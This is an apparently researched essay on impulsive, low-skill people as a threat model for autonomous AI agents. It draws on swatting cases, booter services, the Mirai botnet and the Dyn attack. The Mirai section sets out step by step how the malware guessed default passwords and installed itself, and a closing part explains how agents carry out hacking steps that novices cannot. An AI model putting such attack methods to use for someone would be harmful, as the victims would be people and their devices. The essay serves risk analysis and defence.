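# Impulsive low-skill actors as a threat model for autonomous AI agents

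## Who impulsive low-skill actors are and how they differ from expert adversaries

An impulsive low-skill actor is a person with little technical ability who acts on boredom, a dare, anger or curiosity, with little or no planning. A 14-year-old boy arrested in Bay County, Florida, in September 2026 comes close to this description. He told investigators that he had made a series of swatting calls, which are false emergency reports meant to send armed police to someone's address. One involved Six Flags Magic Mountain, an amusement park in California. Espy (2026), in *Florida teen accused of making several swatting calls, setting vehicle on fire*, reported the motive in a quotation: "He was bored." The boy also admitted setting fire to a vehicle at a towing business near his home. Unlike the fire, the calls did not require him to be at the scene, so they could reach the other side of the country.

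Most security planning focuses on the expert adversary, a skilled attacker who plans, persists and adapts when blocked. Casual actors become a more serious concern once they can hand the work to an agent, an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and carries out many steps from one instruction. The agent's operator, the person who sets it up and instructs it, need not understand those steps or even know what they are.

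A threat model describes who might attack what, with what means, and why. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine for computer crime, each from an actor, a target and a vector (the sequence of events that turns the threat into harm). They rank actors on an existing scale of "operational capacity", from OC1, amateur attempts by hobbyists, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Only one of the nine models, about phishing, has an OC1 actor. They dropped other scenarios as unrealistic, reasoning that hobbyists generally cannot attack critical infrastructure.

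Murray and colleagues also didn't make motive a separate part of the model, because they think an analyst can infer it from the actor and the vector. That is reasonable for a ransomware gang, which wants money, or for a foreign intelligence service, but it works badly for a bored 14-year-old. His choice of tool and target reveals little about why he acted, how much he wanted the result, or whether a single obstacle would have made him move on to something else.

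### Skill, intent and persistence

The phrase "sophisticated attacker" usually covers several distinct qualities. Skill is what a person knows how to do. Strength of intent is how badly they want the harmful result, and so how much effort or money they would spend and how much risk they would take to get it. Persistence is whether they keep going when something goes wrong.

Skill and patience used to go together because learning to break into computers took a very long time. Thomas Holt, a criminologist at Michigan State University, told MSUToday (2019) that low self-control plays a "huge role" among children and teenagers who hack, but that some grow more patient with age and "can sit for hours", long enough to become experts. On this account, skill comes partly from patience. Defenders could fairly assume that a skilled attacker was also patient, and impulsive people mostly stayed unskilled.

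Pulling the qualities apart gives at least four kinds of people.

Pranksters have little skill, a weak motive and little patience. In May 2024, a 14-year-old in Flagler County, Florida, allegedly phoned a middle school and said it would blow up at 11. The sheriff said the teenager did it on a dare, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Teen arrested in Flagler County 'swatting' call to Buddy Taylor Middle School*. NewsRadio WIOD's *Martin County Sheriff* (2026) describes a 15-year-old accused of sending a false bomb threat through a tip-line app to get out of class.

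The profit-seeker is also unskilled, but he wants money and will keep trying as long as it seems to pay. He may buy stolen passwords or rent the means of attack. A common choice is a booter, a website that sells denial-of-service attacks to customers with no skill. These attacks flood a site or network with traffic until it stops working. The traffic often comes from a botnet, a group of hijacked devices controlled by one person.

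The careless experimenter means no harm and may be quite skilled. *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022), by Britain's National Crime Agency, describes young gamers who use booters on opponents without knowing that this is a crime. The agency gives the share of users who don't know as "most" in its summary but "a minority" in a later passage. With an agent, the careless experimenter would be someone who tells it to see what it can get into and then leaves it running unsupervised.

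The expert has the skill, the motive and the patience. He is the person whom the usual defences have in view.

Real people don't always fit neatly into these categories. Anger in particular can produce very strong intent that lasts only an evening. Repetition is also easy to mistake for persistence. The Los Angeles Times' *An 11-year-old Virginia boy is charged with making swatting calls* (2024) describes a child whom Florida authorities accuse of making more than 20 bomb or shooting threats. But repeating something that works each time takes no patience, and the alleged calls don't show what the boy would have done if the first five had failed.

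### Skill and ability

In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that computers have separated skill from ability, which were the same for most of human history. Skill is what a person knows, and ability is what a person can do, including with tools. His example of the earlier situation is the hacker group L0pht, seven of whose members told a US Senate committee in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier writes that this was partly bravado, but that doing anything of the kind took skill. He contrasts them with script kiddies, who attack computers with tools that others wrote and that they barely understand. The spread of such tools increased the number of potential attackers, and Schneier expects AI to increase it much further because models can now carry out attacks with little prompting,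 though skilled users still get more out of them.

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than without it. Friction is any effort, delay, cost or check that stands between wanting to do something and doing it, including the obstacles that used to hold novices back. AI companies add friction by training models to refuse requests the models classify as harmful. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what it would normally refuse. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, operate outside their makers' monitoring. Schneier therefore expects refusals to fail in the long run, as people pass these models around the way they once passed around hacking tools.

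Any doctor knows how to poison someone, and any bridge engineer knows where to put the explosives. Schneier thinks murderous doctors are rare because their long training also instils a moral code, and people with ability but no skill never go through that training. One reader, commenting under his essay, suggested instead that the training screens out dangerous people. A would-be murderer would have to suppress dangerous impulses for a decade while teachers watched for students they should fail, and people with poor impulse control rarely manage that.

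If training works by teaching norms, losing it matters less than Schneier suggests, because most people learn without medical training that poisoning others is wrong. If it works by screening people out, tools that remove the need for training give everyone it used to stop, especially impulsive people, the ability to do harm. Schneier and his reader offer only examples, but the screening explanation fits better with Holt's remark about sitting for hours.

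### The casual actor and the expert compared

The table compares the two extremes. Its entries are tendencies that follow from the definitions, and most of them will have individual exceptions.

| | Casual actor | Expert adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Potentially millions: anyone with the tool and a bad afternoon | Few, because the training takes years |
| Planning | Minutes, or none | Weeks to months |
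| Choice of target | Whatever is close, familiar or annoying | Whatever is worth most to the attacker |
| Reaction to being blocked | Often gives up, or tries something equally easy | Studies the obstacle and comes back another way |
| Traces left | Many; little thought of hiding | Few; hides identity and method |
| Control over the damage | Poor; may not know what the tool will do | Usually good; fits the damage to the purpose |

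A sloppy actor who leaves traces may still go undetected, because traces help only if somebody investigates. *Assessing the Factors Associated With the Detection of Juvenile Hacking Behaviors* (Lee and Holt, 2020) analysed a school survey in which 3,733 pupils said they had hacked. Only about a quarter of them said that anyone had found out the last time they did it.

The row on being blocked matters most for anyone designing safeguards. Simple obstacles prevent much of the harm if casual actors mostly give up, but only move it if they mostly switch to another method, target or time, which criminologists call displacement. The definition of an impulsive actor makes giving up plausible, but it isn't evidence of how often that happens.

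### How small chances add up

Whether the casual actor deserves a defender's attention depends on a multiplication:

Expected harm = number of people × rate of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Murray and colleagues use the same four factors and express their product as economic damage per year. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) similarly argues that risk depends on a model's capability, how often people use that capability, and the consequences of that use.

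All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a billion people have access to a capable agent, and in a given year one in a thousand of them makes a single harmful attempt with it. Two percent of those attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $10,000. Suppose there are also a thousand experts who each make four attempts a year. A quarter of their attempts succeed, and each success does $100,000 of damage.

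Casual users: 1,000,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 × $10,000 = $200 million a year

Experts: 1,000 × 4 × 0.25 × $100,000 = $100 million a year

One user in 1,000 attempts something harmful, and 98% of those attempts fail, but together these users still do twice as much damage as the experts. If one user in 2,000 made an attempt and the other numbers stayed the same, the two groups would do equal damage.

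Changing one assumption can easily reverse the result. If the experts chose better targets, so that each success cost $1 million, their total would rise to $1 billion, five times that of the casual users. If a billion people use a chatbot but only ten million operate an agent that could do the damage, the casual total falls to $2 million. The equation should count only people who have the dangerous tool, and they may be far fewer than the people who use AI. A safeguard that casual users cannot get past also lowers their total, by reducing their chance of success. If it cuts that chance from 2 in 100 to 1 in 2,000, the original $200 million falls to $5 million.

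An anonymous commenter on Schneier's essay objected that even if there are vastly more script kiddies than before, a given defence will either stop all of them or let all of them in. In the example, a million attempts with a 2% chance each would give about 20,000 successes a year if the attempts were independent. They are not independent if everybody uses the same agent to try the same trick on the same software. In the extreme case, there is a 98% chance that nobody succeeds and a 2% chance that all million do. The average is still 20,000, but the planner now faces many years with no damage and an occasional year with $10 billion of it. The objection is a good one against judging danger by the number of attackers alone, though it does not make the expected harm any smaller.

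The four factors also tend to change together. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* argued in February 2025 that opportunistic people with little experience adopt the tools that require the least expertise, though it noted that few attackers had adopted AI. An easier tool can attract more people, lead each of them to try more often, and make each attempt more likely to succeed. If it doubled all four factors, expected harm would rise sixteenfold. Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI of 2025 raised total risk in seven of their nine scenarios, with all four factors contributing, but they found no consistent pattern of AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones. Their figures are estimates by experts and by language models playing experts, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact values.

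### What is known of motives

The rate of attempts depends on motive more than the other factors do, and most of the evidence about it concerns young people. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, analysed 215 reports of insider breaches in education between January 2022 and August 2024. Its *Insider threat of students leading to increasing number of cyber attacks* (2025) attributes 57% of the incidents to students. Stolen login details caused 30% of all incidents. Students were behind nearly all of those, which made up roughly half of the student incidents, and they had often guessed a weak password or found one written on paper. Only 5% of all incidents involved sophisticated techniques.

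People with little skill can still expose a lot of data. One student used a staff login to get into a college system and viewed, changed or deleted the records of more than 9,000 people. Three Year 11 pupils (aged 15 or 16) used password-cracking tools from the internet to break into a system holding data on more than 1,400 students. They said they wanted to test their skills. Two belonged to a hackers' forum, which makes the break-in seem less impulsive.

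The ICO lists dares, notoriety, money, revenge and rivalry as reasons why children hack, but does not count how many of the 215 incidents had each motive. We can therefore infer little from its analysis about how many young intruders act on impulse, though it is good evidence that they need little skill.

The National Crime Agency describes young people who start offending after being attacked themselves. Someone knocks a gamer offline with a booter or takes over a teenager's social media account. The victim looks up how it was done, experiments, and then does it to others, for revenge or to win. Many learn from videos before they ever visit a forum. They also wrongly believe that the police take no interest in such small offences. Most stop after contact with the police or after leaving the friends who encouraged them. Of 67 young people in denial-of-service cases the agency examined, eight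 went on to more serious offences. The agency lists high IQ and an interest in technology among the likely signs of risk, so low skill does not imply low intelligence, and some of these beginners will become more skilled.

Much of the offending is so minor that counting it overstates the number of would-be hackers. In a survey publicised by the National Crime Agency, 20% of children aged 10 to 16, and 25% of those who play games, did things that break Britain's Computer Misuse Act. The agency's examples of low-level offences include buying something with the card details saved on another person's account. The survey does suggest that a very large number of people will break the law when it takes one click and nobody has told them it is illegal.

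Earlier interviews with offenders point to status as a motive. The National Crime Agency found that completing a challenge and proving oneself to peers mattered more than money, according to Help Net Security's *What motivates youngsters to get into cybercrime?*. One man jailed for computer misuse and fraud said offending "made me popular". The average cybercrime suspect in 2015 was 17, according to Infosecurity Magazine, compared with about 37 in the agency's drugs cases. The agency cautions in *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017) that the report rests on few interviews. These offenders were young and often unskilled at the start, but not obviously impulsive, because a reputation takes months to build.

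The best evidence on impulsiveness itself comes from criminological research on low self-control, a personality trait that combines acting on impulse, taking risks and failing to foresee consequences. Lee and Holt used survey answers from 51,059 pupils in 30 countries, of whom 7.3% reported hacking. The survey used 12 questions to score self-control from 0 to 100. Pupils with lower scores were more likely to have hacked, whether or not they had been found out. The effect was moderate. Based on the published coefficients, a score one standard deviation (about 20 points) lower is associated with about 38% higher odds of undetected hacking, other things equal. For pupils who had downloaded music or films, the odds were about five times as high as for those who had not.

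The pupils answered between 2005 and 2007, mostly on paper. The questionnaire let them decide what "hacking" meant and did not record their technical skill. The self-control scale also mixes impulsiveness with temper, self-centredness and a taste for risk. It measures general traits, so a pupil with low self-control may still have planned a particular break-in for weeks.

Young people's friends may matter as much as their own character in whether they take up hacking. *Risk factors for juvenile cybercrime* (Wissink, Standaert and colleagues, 2023) pooled 48 publications, ten of them on hacking. Having friends who break rules stood out as a risk factor for hacking, while preoccupation with computers had a smaller effect. This fits the dares and rivalries on the ICO's list, and the gamers who learn from other players how to attack each other, better than it fits the picture of a bored boy acting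 alone.

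## What script kiddies, the Mirai botnet and swatting show

People with little technical skill did serious damage long before AI agents existed, using tools and resources that weren't their own. Script kiddies run attack software that others wrote, botnet operators use other people's machines, and swatters use false reports to send police to a victim's address. In each case the person supplies little more than a target and a motive, which is roughly what an operator supplies to an agent. These cases are the best record we have of what happens when the ability to do harm becomes easy to get, although several of the best-known offenders were more patient than their reputation suggests.

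### Borrowed tools

In February 2000 Michael Calce, a 15-year-old from the Montreal area who called himself MafiaBoy, knocked Yahoo offline. He did the same to CNN, Amazon and eBay within days, and President Clinton called industry executives to the White House to discuss internet security. Calce ran other people's software on university computers he had already broken into. His boasts in chat rooms helped investigators find him, and a youth court later gave him eight months in open custody. His use of borrowed tools and his carelessness about leaving traces fit the usual picture of a script kiddie. He was less clearly impulsive, because he had to break into the university computers beforehand.

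Booters later made that preparation unnecessary. The customer pays and names a target, and someone else's equipment carries out the attack. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported in 2016, from leaked records, that vDOS, a booter owned by two 18-year-old Israelis, had taken in more than $600,000 over two years and carried out more than 150,000 attacks, or roughly $4 per attack.

Only the person who builds the site needs skill in this business, and thousands of customers can use that skill without learning anything. The owner has a commercial reason to make the site easy to use, and no such reason to ask why a customer wants to attack the target. The fee and any fear of being caught are all that still deter customers, which is one reason police have since sent them warnings as well as closing sites. A fee of a few dollars may stop a child who has no payment card, but it is unlikely to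 stop an angry adult.

The customer still gets very little control. He buys a temporary outage, and when the paid time runs out, the traffic stops and the target still has its data. He can't use the purchase for theft or sabotage, because he never commands the machines himself.

### Borrowed machines

Mirai was malicious software that in 2016 took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers and used them to flood targets with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, USENIX Security 2017) traced its growth over seven months. The researchers watched the traffic that reached a block of 4.7 million internet addresses. They identified Mirai's probes by a number in each one that is normally random but in Mirai always equalled the destination address. They counted 116.2 billion such packets, when chance alone would have produced about 86.

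A device infected with Mirai, called a bot, probed random internet addresses for devices that accepted remote logins through an old protocol called Telnet. When a device answered, the bot tried ten pairs of username and password, picked at random from a list of 62, many of them factory settings. If one worked, the bot reported the address and login to a server. A separate loader program then logged in, identified the type of system and installed a matching copy of Mirai. The new copy deleted its own file to avoid notice, shut down competing malware, and waited for attack commands while it searched for more devices to infect.

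Suppose a device used one of the 62 username and password pairs on Mirai's list, each equally likely, and a bot tried ten different pairs. The bot would get in about 16% of the time (10/62). After 13 independent visits by bots, the chance that at least one had succeeded would be 1 − (52/62)¹³, or about 90%. A person guessing by hand might well give up after a few failures, but Mirai's software kept trying, so the person running it needed no persistence at this stage.

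Mirai's first known scan, on August 1, 2016, lasted about two hours and came from a single address at an American hosting company. The botnet appeared about 40 minutes after the scan ended. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 834 devices scanning within the first minute, 11,000 infections within ten minutes and about 64,500 within 20 hours. The number of infected devices doubled about every 75 minutes at first, which was slow for a computer worm; the earlier worm Code Red had doubled every 37 minutes. Mirai levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September, peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November, and fell to roughly 100,000 by late February 2017.

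Most of these machines were weak, sending probes at an estimated rate below 250 bytes per second. The true rate was probably higher, because bots also paused to guess passwords and carry out commands. SQL Slammer, a worm that had infected ordinary servers, scanned about 6,000 times faster. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of the infected devices, while half of the victims of Mirai's later attacks were in the United States. The cameras' owners had little reason to notice the infection, since their devices mostly kept working.

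Each device was weak, but together they could send a large amount of traffic. In mid-September the original botnet began attacking OVH, a large French hosting company. On September 21 it hit Krebs on Security, the blog of the journalist who had exposed vDOS earlier that month. The traffic reached 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average of the 269 attacks on the site since 2012. In one sample of 12,847 attacking addresses, 96.4% matched devices that were scanning with Mirai's fingerprint.

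### Skilled authors and their copycats

Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that "novice malicious techniques" could threaten even some of the best-defended targets. Anyone can guess a factory password, but "novice" would be the wrong word for Mirai's developers. BASHLITE, an older malware family, already guessed default logins using six usernames and 14 passwords. Mirai's developers added logins for particular brands of device and wrote a much faster scanner. Between August 7 and September 30, at least 24 versions of Mirai turned up on VirusTotal, a site where people submit suspicious files. Over that period, the developers began using domain names for the control servers, added passwords and made the program attack rival malware more aggressively.

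Three men later pleaded guilty to creating Mirai. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*, two of them, Paras Jha and Dalton Norman, also pleaded guilty over a second botnet, for which they infected more than 100,000 devices, most of them in the United States, between December 2016 and February 2017. It was used for click fraud, in which hijacked devices generate false clicks on advertisements. Jha was 21 when he pleaded guilty. He had also attacked the network of Rutgers University, where he was a student, on and off from November 2014 to September 2016, according to TechTarget's *Mirai creators and operators plead guilty to federal charges*. Nearly two years of attacks and two working botnets do not fit the description of an impulsive low-skill actor, even though Jha was young and attacking his own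 university looks like a student's grudge.

On September 30, 2016, Jha posted Mirai's source code on a criminal forum. Anyone who could set up a few servers could now run a botnet that had taken skilled people months to develop. Antonakakis and colleagues later found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. This suggests many separate owners, although the researchers could not link each group to a person. Over about five months, they recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets.

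The copycats did very different things with the code. One group kept adding passwords but ranked only 19th of the 33 by the researchers' rough measure of size. The top-ranked group, which carried out the attack on Dyn described below, showed no sign of having improved its software. But the November peak of 600,000 devices came after someone added a way to break into home routers through a software flaw instead of by guessing passwords. So the published code was enough for a very large attack, but a skilled person could still do much more with it, as Schneier expects with AI.

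Some of the attacks look like the work of people who barely understood the botnet they were using. At least one command told the bots to attack the entire internet, all four billion or so addresses at once. Traffic spread that thinly can't have done much. Botnet owners also attacked each other. Of 93 clusters of control servers, grouped by the commands they issued, 26 were themselves targets of Mirai attacks.

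Many of the attacks were aimed at gaming. A Brazilian company that ran Minecraft servers was among the three most frequent targets, with 318 attacks, and one Runescape server received 73. Of the attack commands that specified a port, which hints at the type of service under attack, 9.2% pointed to Minecraft and 3.4% to Runescape, or roughly one in eight combined. The true share may be higher, because a command aimed at a player's home connection need not specify a game's port. Targets outside gaming included a Russian cooking blog, an Italian politician's website and two sites of Chinese dissidents. The most frequent target, with 616 attacks, was the Liberian phone company Lonestar Cell. A British hacker, Daniel Kaye, later admitted attacking it for pay on behalf of someone at a rival company.

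### The attack on Dyn

On October 21, 2016, three weeks after Jha published the code, an attack on Dyn made much of the web hard to reach for several hours. Dyn, a New Hampshire company, ran part of the domain name system, which turns names such as twitter.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. According to TechTarget, early reports blamed foreign governments for the Mirai attacks, including this one, a natural guess for anyone who judges an attacker's skill by the size of the damage.

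By 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues had inferred that whoever attacked Dyn was going after gaming services and had hit Dyn's other customers by accident. They had recorded 23 attack commands against Dyn between 11:07 and 16:55 Universal Time. Most of the attacks lasted about 25 seconds, but the last two ran for one hour and five hours. The targeted addresses were all linked to the name servers of Sony's PlayStation Network, an online gaming service. Between these attacks, the same botnet attacked Xbox Live, a game hosting company and servers that probably belonged to the game platform Steam.

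Court records confirmed this three years later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016* (2020) describes an unnamed offender who was a juvenile at the time. This person and others built a botnet from a variant of Mirai in September and October 2016, and the offender wanted to take the PlayStation Network offline for a sustained period. The attacks cut off or disrupted not only Sony but also Twitter, Amazon, PayPal, Tumblr, Netflix and Southern New Hampshire University. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue. Dyn, the university and others also lost money through missed advertising revenue and repair costs.

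The damage spread because these companies shared a supplier. The attackers did not need to know this, and nothing in the announcement suggests that they meant to hit Netflix. The harm per success, one of the factors in expected harm, depended here on how many other services relied on the same name servers rather than on the attackers' ambition. An expert who wanted only to annoy PlayStation users would probably have chosen a narrower method.

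The U.S. Department of Justice says the juvenile conspired with others from about 2015 until November 2016 to create and run botnets, mainly against gamers and gaming platforms. That is at least a year of work, so the behaviour was not a passing impulse, even if the motive may sound childish. The case is good evidence that teenagers can do national damage with someone else's code, but we can learn little from it about attacks made out of boredom or on a dare.

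### What shrank Mirai, and the default-password laws

Mirai did not survive a restart, so unplugging an infected camera removed it, but another bot could soon guess the same password and reinfect the camera. Lasting reductions came from companies that controlled many devices at once. Between September 2016 and February 2017, the number of bots fell by 98.5% on Telefónica Colombia's network and by 90.2% on that of the Vietnamese provider VNPT. Antonakakis and colleagues took this as a sign that some network providers had acted against the botnet. After the router variant caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom in November, the company could fix its customers' routers quickly because it had an automatic update system.

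The copycats also competed for much the same pool of badly protected devices, and each copy of Mirai shut down its rivals. Publishing the code therefore increased the number of people who could launch an attack much more than it increased their total attack capacity. Targets adapted too. Google's protection service took over the defence of Krebs's blog, so an attacker would then have had to outlast one of the largest networks in the world.

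Lawmakers have targeted factory passwords. California has required "reasonable" security features in connected devices since January 2020. For remote logins, a maker can satisfy the law by giving each device its own password or by forcing the buyer to set a new one before first use. Britain banned universal default passwords on consumer connected products in April 2024 and also required manufacturers to state how long they will supply security updates. Unlike warnings to offenders, these rules don't depend on the attacker's motive or skill, because they remove the easy login. They also don't rely on a camera's owner to know that it has a password.

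Password laws do nothing for the cameras and routers that people already own, and they address only one way of breaking into devices. Antonakakis and colleagues called randomised passwords a "first step" and predicted that later attacks would use software flaws, as the router variant already had. They also recommended automatic updates and devices that refuse remote connections unless the owner turns them on. In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, measured an attack of 29.7 terabits per second, nearly 50 times the size of the attack on Krebs. It came from a botnet called Aisuru, which borrows from Mirai's code. Password laws raise the skill needed to build a botnet, but this helps against novices only until someone with that skill publishes one or rents it out.

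### Borrowed police

Swatting needs even less equipment than a booter. Making the false report takes a few minutes. The officers bring the weapons and the authority to break down a door, and the caller can be on the other side of the country, like the boy in Bay County.

Swatting works because a dispatcher can't safely ignore a report. Suppose p is the chance that a report is true, L the harm from ignoring a real emergency and C the harm from sending armed police to a false one. Sending police is the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or when p is greater than C ÷ (C + L). If ignoring a real shooting is 100 times as bad as answering a false report (an invented figure), the threshold is 1 in 101. A dispatcher who is 95% sure that a call is a hoax should still send police, so the caller's story only has to be slightly plausible.

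On December 28, 2017, a false report led a police officer to kill an unarmed man in Wichita, Kansas. Two *Call of Duty* players, Casey Viner in Ohio and Shane Gaskill in Wichita, had fallen out over a match with a $1.50 wager. Viner asked Tyler Barriss, a 25-year-old in Los Angeles, to swat Gaskill. Gaskill gave out an address where he no longer lived and dared Barriss to go ahead. Barriss told the authorities that he had shot his father and was holding his family at gunpoint. Andrew Finch, a 28-year-old who lived at the address and had no part in the quarrel, came to the door to see what was happening, and the officer shot him. A federal judge sentenced Barriss to 20 years in prison in 2019, and prosecutors brought no charges against the officer.

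This case comes closer than the Dyn case to harm from an impulse, but the impulse was Viner's. He was angry about a game and knew whom to ask. Barriss had made many earlier hoax threats and knew what to say. Booter customers and their suppliers divide the work in the same way, since the customer has a short-lived grudge and the supplier already has the means to act on it. Finch's death did not require anyone involved to want it, and Viner and Barriss did not even know he existed.

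The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting* attributes more than 375 swatting and threat calls between about August 2022 and January 2024, or roughly five a week, to Alan Filion, a teenager from Lancaster, California. He threatened religious institutions, schools, universities, government officials and private individuals across the United States. Police Magazine (2025) reports that he offered swatting for a fee, that he was 16 when he made most of the calls, and that in some cases officers entered buildings with weapons drawn and detained people. In February 2025, a judge sentenced him to four years in prison, followed by three years of supervised release (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025).

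Filion needed few technical skills to do this much harm, but he was about as persistent as anyone in this field. His customers did not need that persistence. The Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) puts the typical price of a false emergency from such services at $50 to $75, whether it closes a school or sends armed police to a home. Someone who is furious tonight can pay that to have police sent to another person's door without making the call himself. Nobody has counted how many customers act in that state and how many have planned it for weeks.

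### Swatting in 2026

The Public Safety Threat Alliance is an information-sharing group run by Motorola Solutions, which sells equipment to emergency services. It surveyed emergency-call professionals between December 2025 and January 2026, together with APCO International, their professional association. Of 766 respondents, 641 said their centre had handled at least one swatting incident in the previous year. Of those, 473 reported one to five incidents, 100 reported six to ten, and 68 reported more than ten. Of the remaining respondents, 65 reported none and 60 could not say.

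Taking the lowest number in each band gives a minimum of 473 × 1 + 100 × 6 + 68 × 11 = 1,821 incidents. Some hoaxes may be counted more than once, because APCO International's *Understanding the Growing Threat of Swatting* describes the respondents as professionals, two of whom may work at the same centre, and because one call can involve more than one centre. People who had dealt with swatting may also have been more likely to answer. A single survey can't establish the "statistical surge" that the Public Safety Threat Alliance describes, and the Alliance's own account of the method says that the results do not measure change over time. Swatting is still plainly a routine problem for many American call centres. A separate count in the same publication lists more than 850 verified swatting calls to schools in the 2023–24 school year.

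Private homes were the most frequent targets, followed by schools and campuses. Some recent cases again involve games. In February 2026 a caller claimed to have shot his wife, and deputies found that the address belonged to an online gaming company employee who had been swatted before. In April a man threatened to shoot up a middle school "because that is what we do". That sounds more like membership in a group than a personal grievance, which fits the earlier evidence about friends. The Public Safety Threat Alliance attributes many recent calls to organised groups, including one group that targeted ten universities in 2025, and considers the lone prankster largely a thing of the past. Its evidence comes mostly from cases that investigators managed to connect, so it is biased towards organised callers.

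Some callers now use synthetic voices, as well as playing recorded gunfire and screams in the background. The survey produced 262 reports of AI-generated voices. This is probably the number of respondents who had encountered one, since the neighbouring figures count respondents. If so, it is about a third of them. Call-takers identified these voices by a robotic tone, a flat rhythm or odd phrasing, and nobody checked the recordings in a laboratory. Some of the voices could have been nervous teenagers reading from a script, and call-takers would not have noticed a very good synthetic voice. In one case from March 2026, an AI-generated voice demanded $10,000 from a police dispatcher and threatened to set off a bomb.

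The dispatcher's calculation suggests that better voices have a limited effect, because a caller who seems 20% believable already gets a police response. Seeming 80% believable wouldn't change that, though it may make the officers more frightened. A synthetic voice could also help people whom dispatchers now catch easily, such as children whose voices give away their age or pranksters who can't stop laughing. And software can make many calls while its user does something else. The survey didn't measure any of these effects or show that the synthetic calls did more harm than the human ones.

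Dispatchers screen calls mainly to decide how to respond, because they can rarely ignore one. They work under what the Public Safety Threat Alliance calls a "no-fail" mandate, treating every report as genuine until they have definite proof that it isn't. In the meantime, they can ask for details that only someone at the scene would know. They can also call a school or security office directly, which works best if they have agreed on a contact in advance. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, describes how call-takers alert a supervisor when something feels wrong and share their doubts with the officers on their way. Officers who know that a call may be a hoax can watch the house for a minute before they approach it, which might have saved Finch's life in Wichita.

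Summarising the survey in *Defending ECCs Against Swatting* (August 2026), Megan Bixler, APCO's director of technology, wrote that many emergency call centres lack formal training or written procedures for swatting. Dispatchers whose centres do train for it report more confidence in their questions, but the survey did not test whether they spot more hoaxes. Poor record-keeping helps repeat callers, because someone who calls five neighbouring counties may look like five different people. Of the 766 respondents, 598 said they report incidents to local investigators and only 152 to the FBI, while 277 said that no central authority tracks their cases.

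Most swatting calls do limited harm because officers arrive, find nobody hurt and leave. Even so, these calls can frighten people, close schools and keep officers from real emergencies. Deaths are rare compared with the number of calls, but they can happen without police firing a shot. In April 2020, Mark Herring, a 60-year-old in Tennessee, died of a heart attack after people who wanted his Twitter username used a false report to send police to his home.

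### Where the comparison with agents is weak

The cameras that Mirai infected accepted commands from anyone who had the password. A booter's owner wanted the customer's money, and a dispatcher has a duty to send help. Nobody the attackers relied on had both the power to refuse and a good reason to. A company that hosts an AI agent has both, and it can also keep records and close accounts. To that extent, the history is too pessimistic a guide to hosted agents. After Jha posted Mirai's source code on September 30, 2016, nobody could take it back or see who was using it. Open-weight models are similar, so the history is a better guide to them.

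Each of the older tools also did only one thing. A script kiddie's program for knocking a site offline could not also read the victim's email. This made defence easier, because changing factory passwords or checking incoming traffic dealt with the whole method until somebody skilled wrote a new one. Agents can use many tools, so a user whose first route is blocked may not have to wait for a programmer to find another, and the history is probably too reassuring on this point.

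Thirty-three Mirai botnets had to share the same vulnerable devices, and a city has only so many armed officers to send to swatting calls. Two people who use the same AI model don't take it away from each other in this way, though they pay for computing power, and a victim may fix a flaw after the first attack.

The largest weakness of these cases is that they offer little evidence about people who act on a whim. Jha, the juvenile in the Dyn case and Filion all kept going for a year or more. Their cases show how much people with little technical skill can do with borrowed power or, in Jha's case, how much others can do with a skilled author's work. Viner and the unknown number of gamers who paid a few dollars to knock an opponent offline come closest to acting on a whim. Prosecutors rarely bring a case against someone who opened a booter's payment page, lost interest and closed it, so court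 records cannot show how many people even that small obstacle turned away.

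## How agents supply the skill a novice lacks

A script kiddie needs someone more skilled to have already written a tool for the job. Chatbots reduced that dependence by writing code on request, but users still had to get the code working, and many beginners couldn't. An agent also gets the code working. RAND, an American research institute, tested people with chatbots in late 2025 and an agent in 2026 on the same hacking exercises, and the agent easily solved exercises that nearly all the people had failed.

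### From advice to action

A chatbot can help an untrained person who wants to break into a neglected web server by explaining how such servers usually fail, suggesting a scanning program and writing a script. The user still has to install the program, work out where to type the command, and interpret forty lines of output or an error message. They can paste the output back into the chat, but if they paste the wrong part or don't mention which system they are using, the next answer may be worse than the first. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which chatbots helped novices produce working code and commands faster, but working code is only one part of an attack.

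An agent can use the same model as a chatbot, but its software runs the model's commands and returns the results directly to the model, which uses them to choose the next step. Researchers call this a plan–act–observe loop. It continues until the task is finished or the time or money runs out.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) names three things that put beginners off hacking exercises: complicated sets of tools, unfamiliar output, and the need to coordinate several steps. A chatbot can help with all three, but the user still does most of the work.

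| Step | With a chatbot | With an agent | Where novices get stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a method | The user picks from suggestions | The agent picks one | They can't tell which suggestion fits the target |
| Setting up tools | The user installs them | The agent usually installs them | Missing parts, wrong versions |
| Writing code | The chatbot | The agent | They can't judge whether the code is any good |
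| Running it | The user | The agent | Typing it in the wrong place, or with the wrong settings |
| Reading the result | The user, or the chatbot if the user pastes it in | The agent | They don't know which line matters |
| Trying again | The user, for as long as they can stand it | The agent | They give up |

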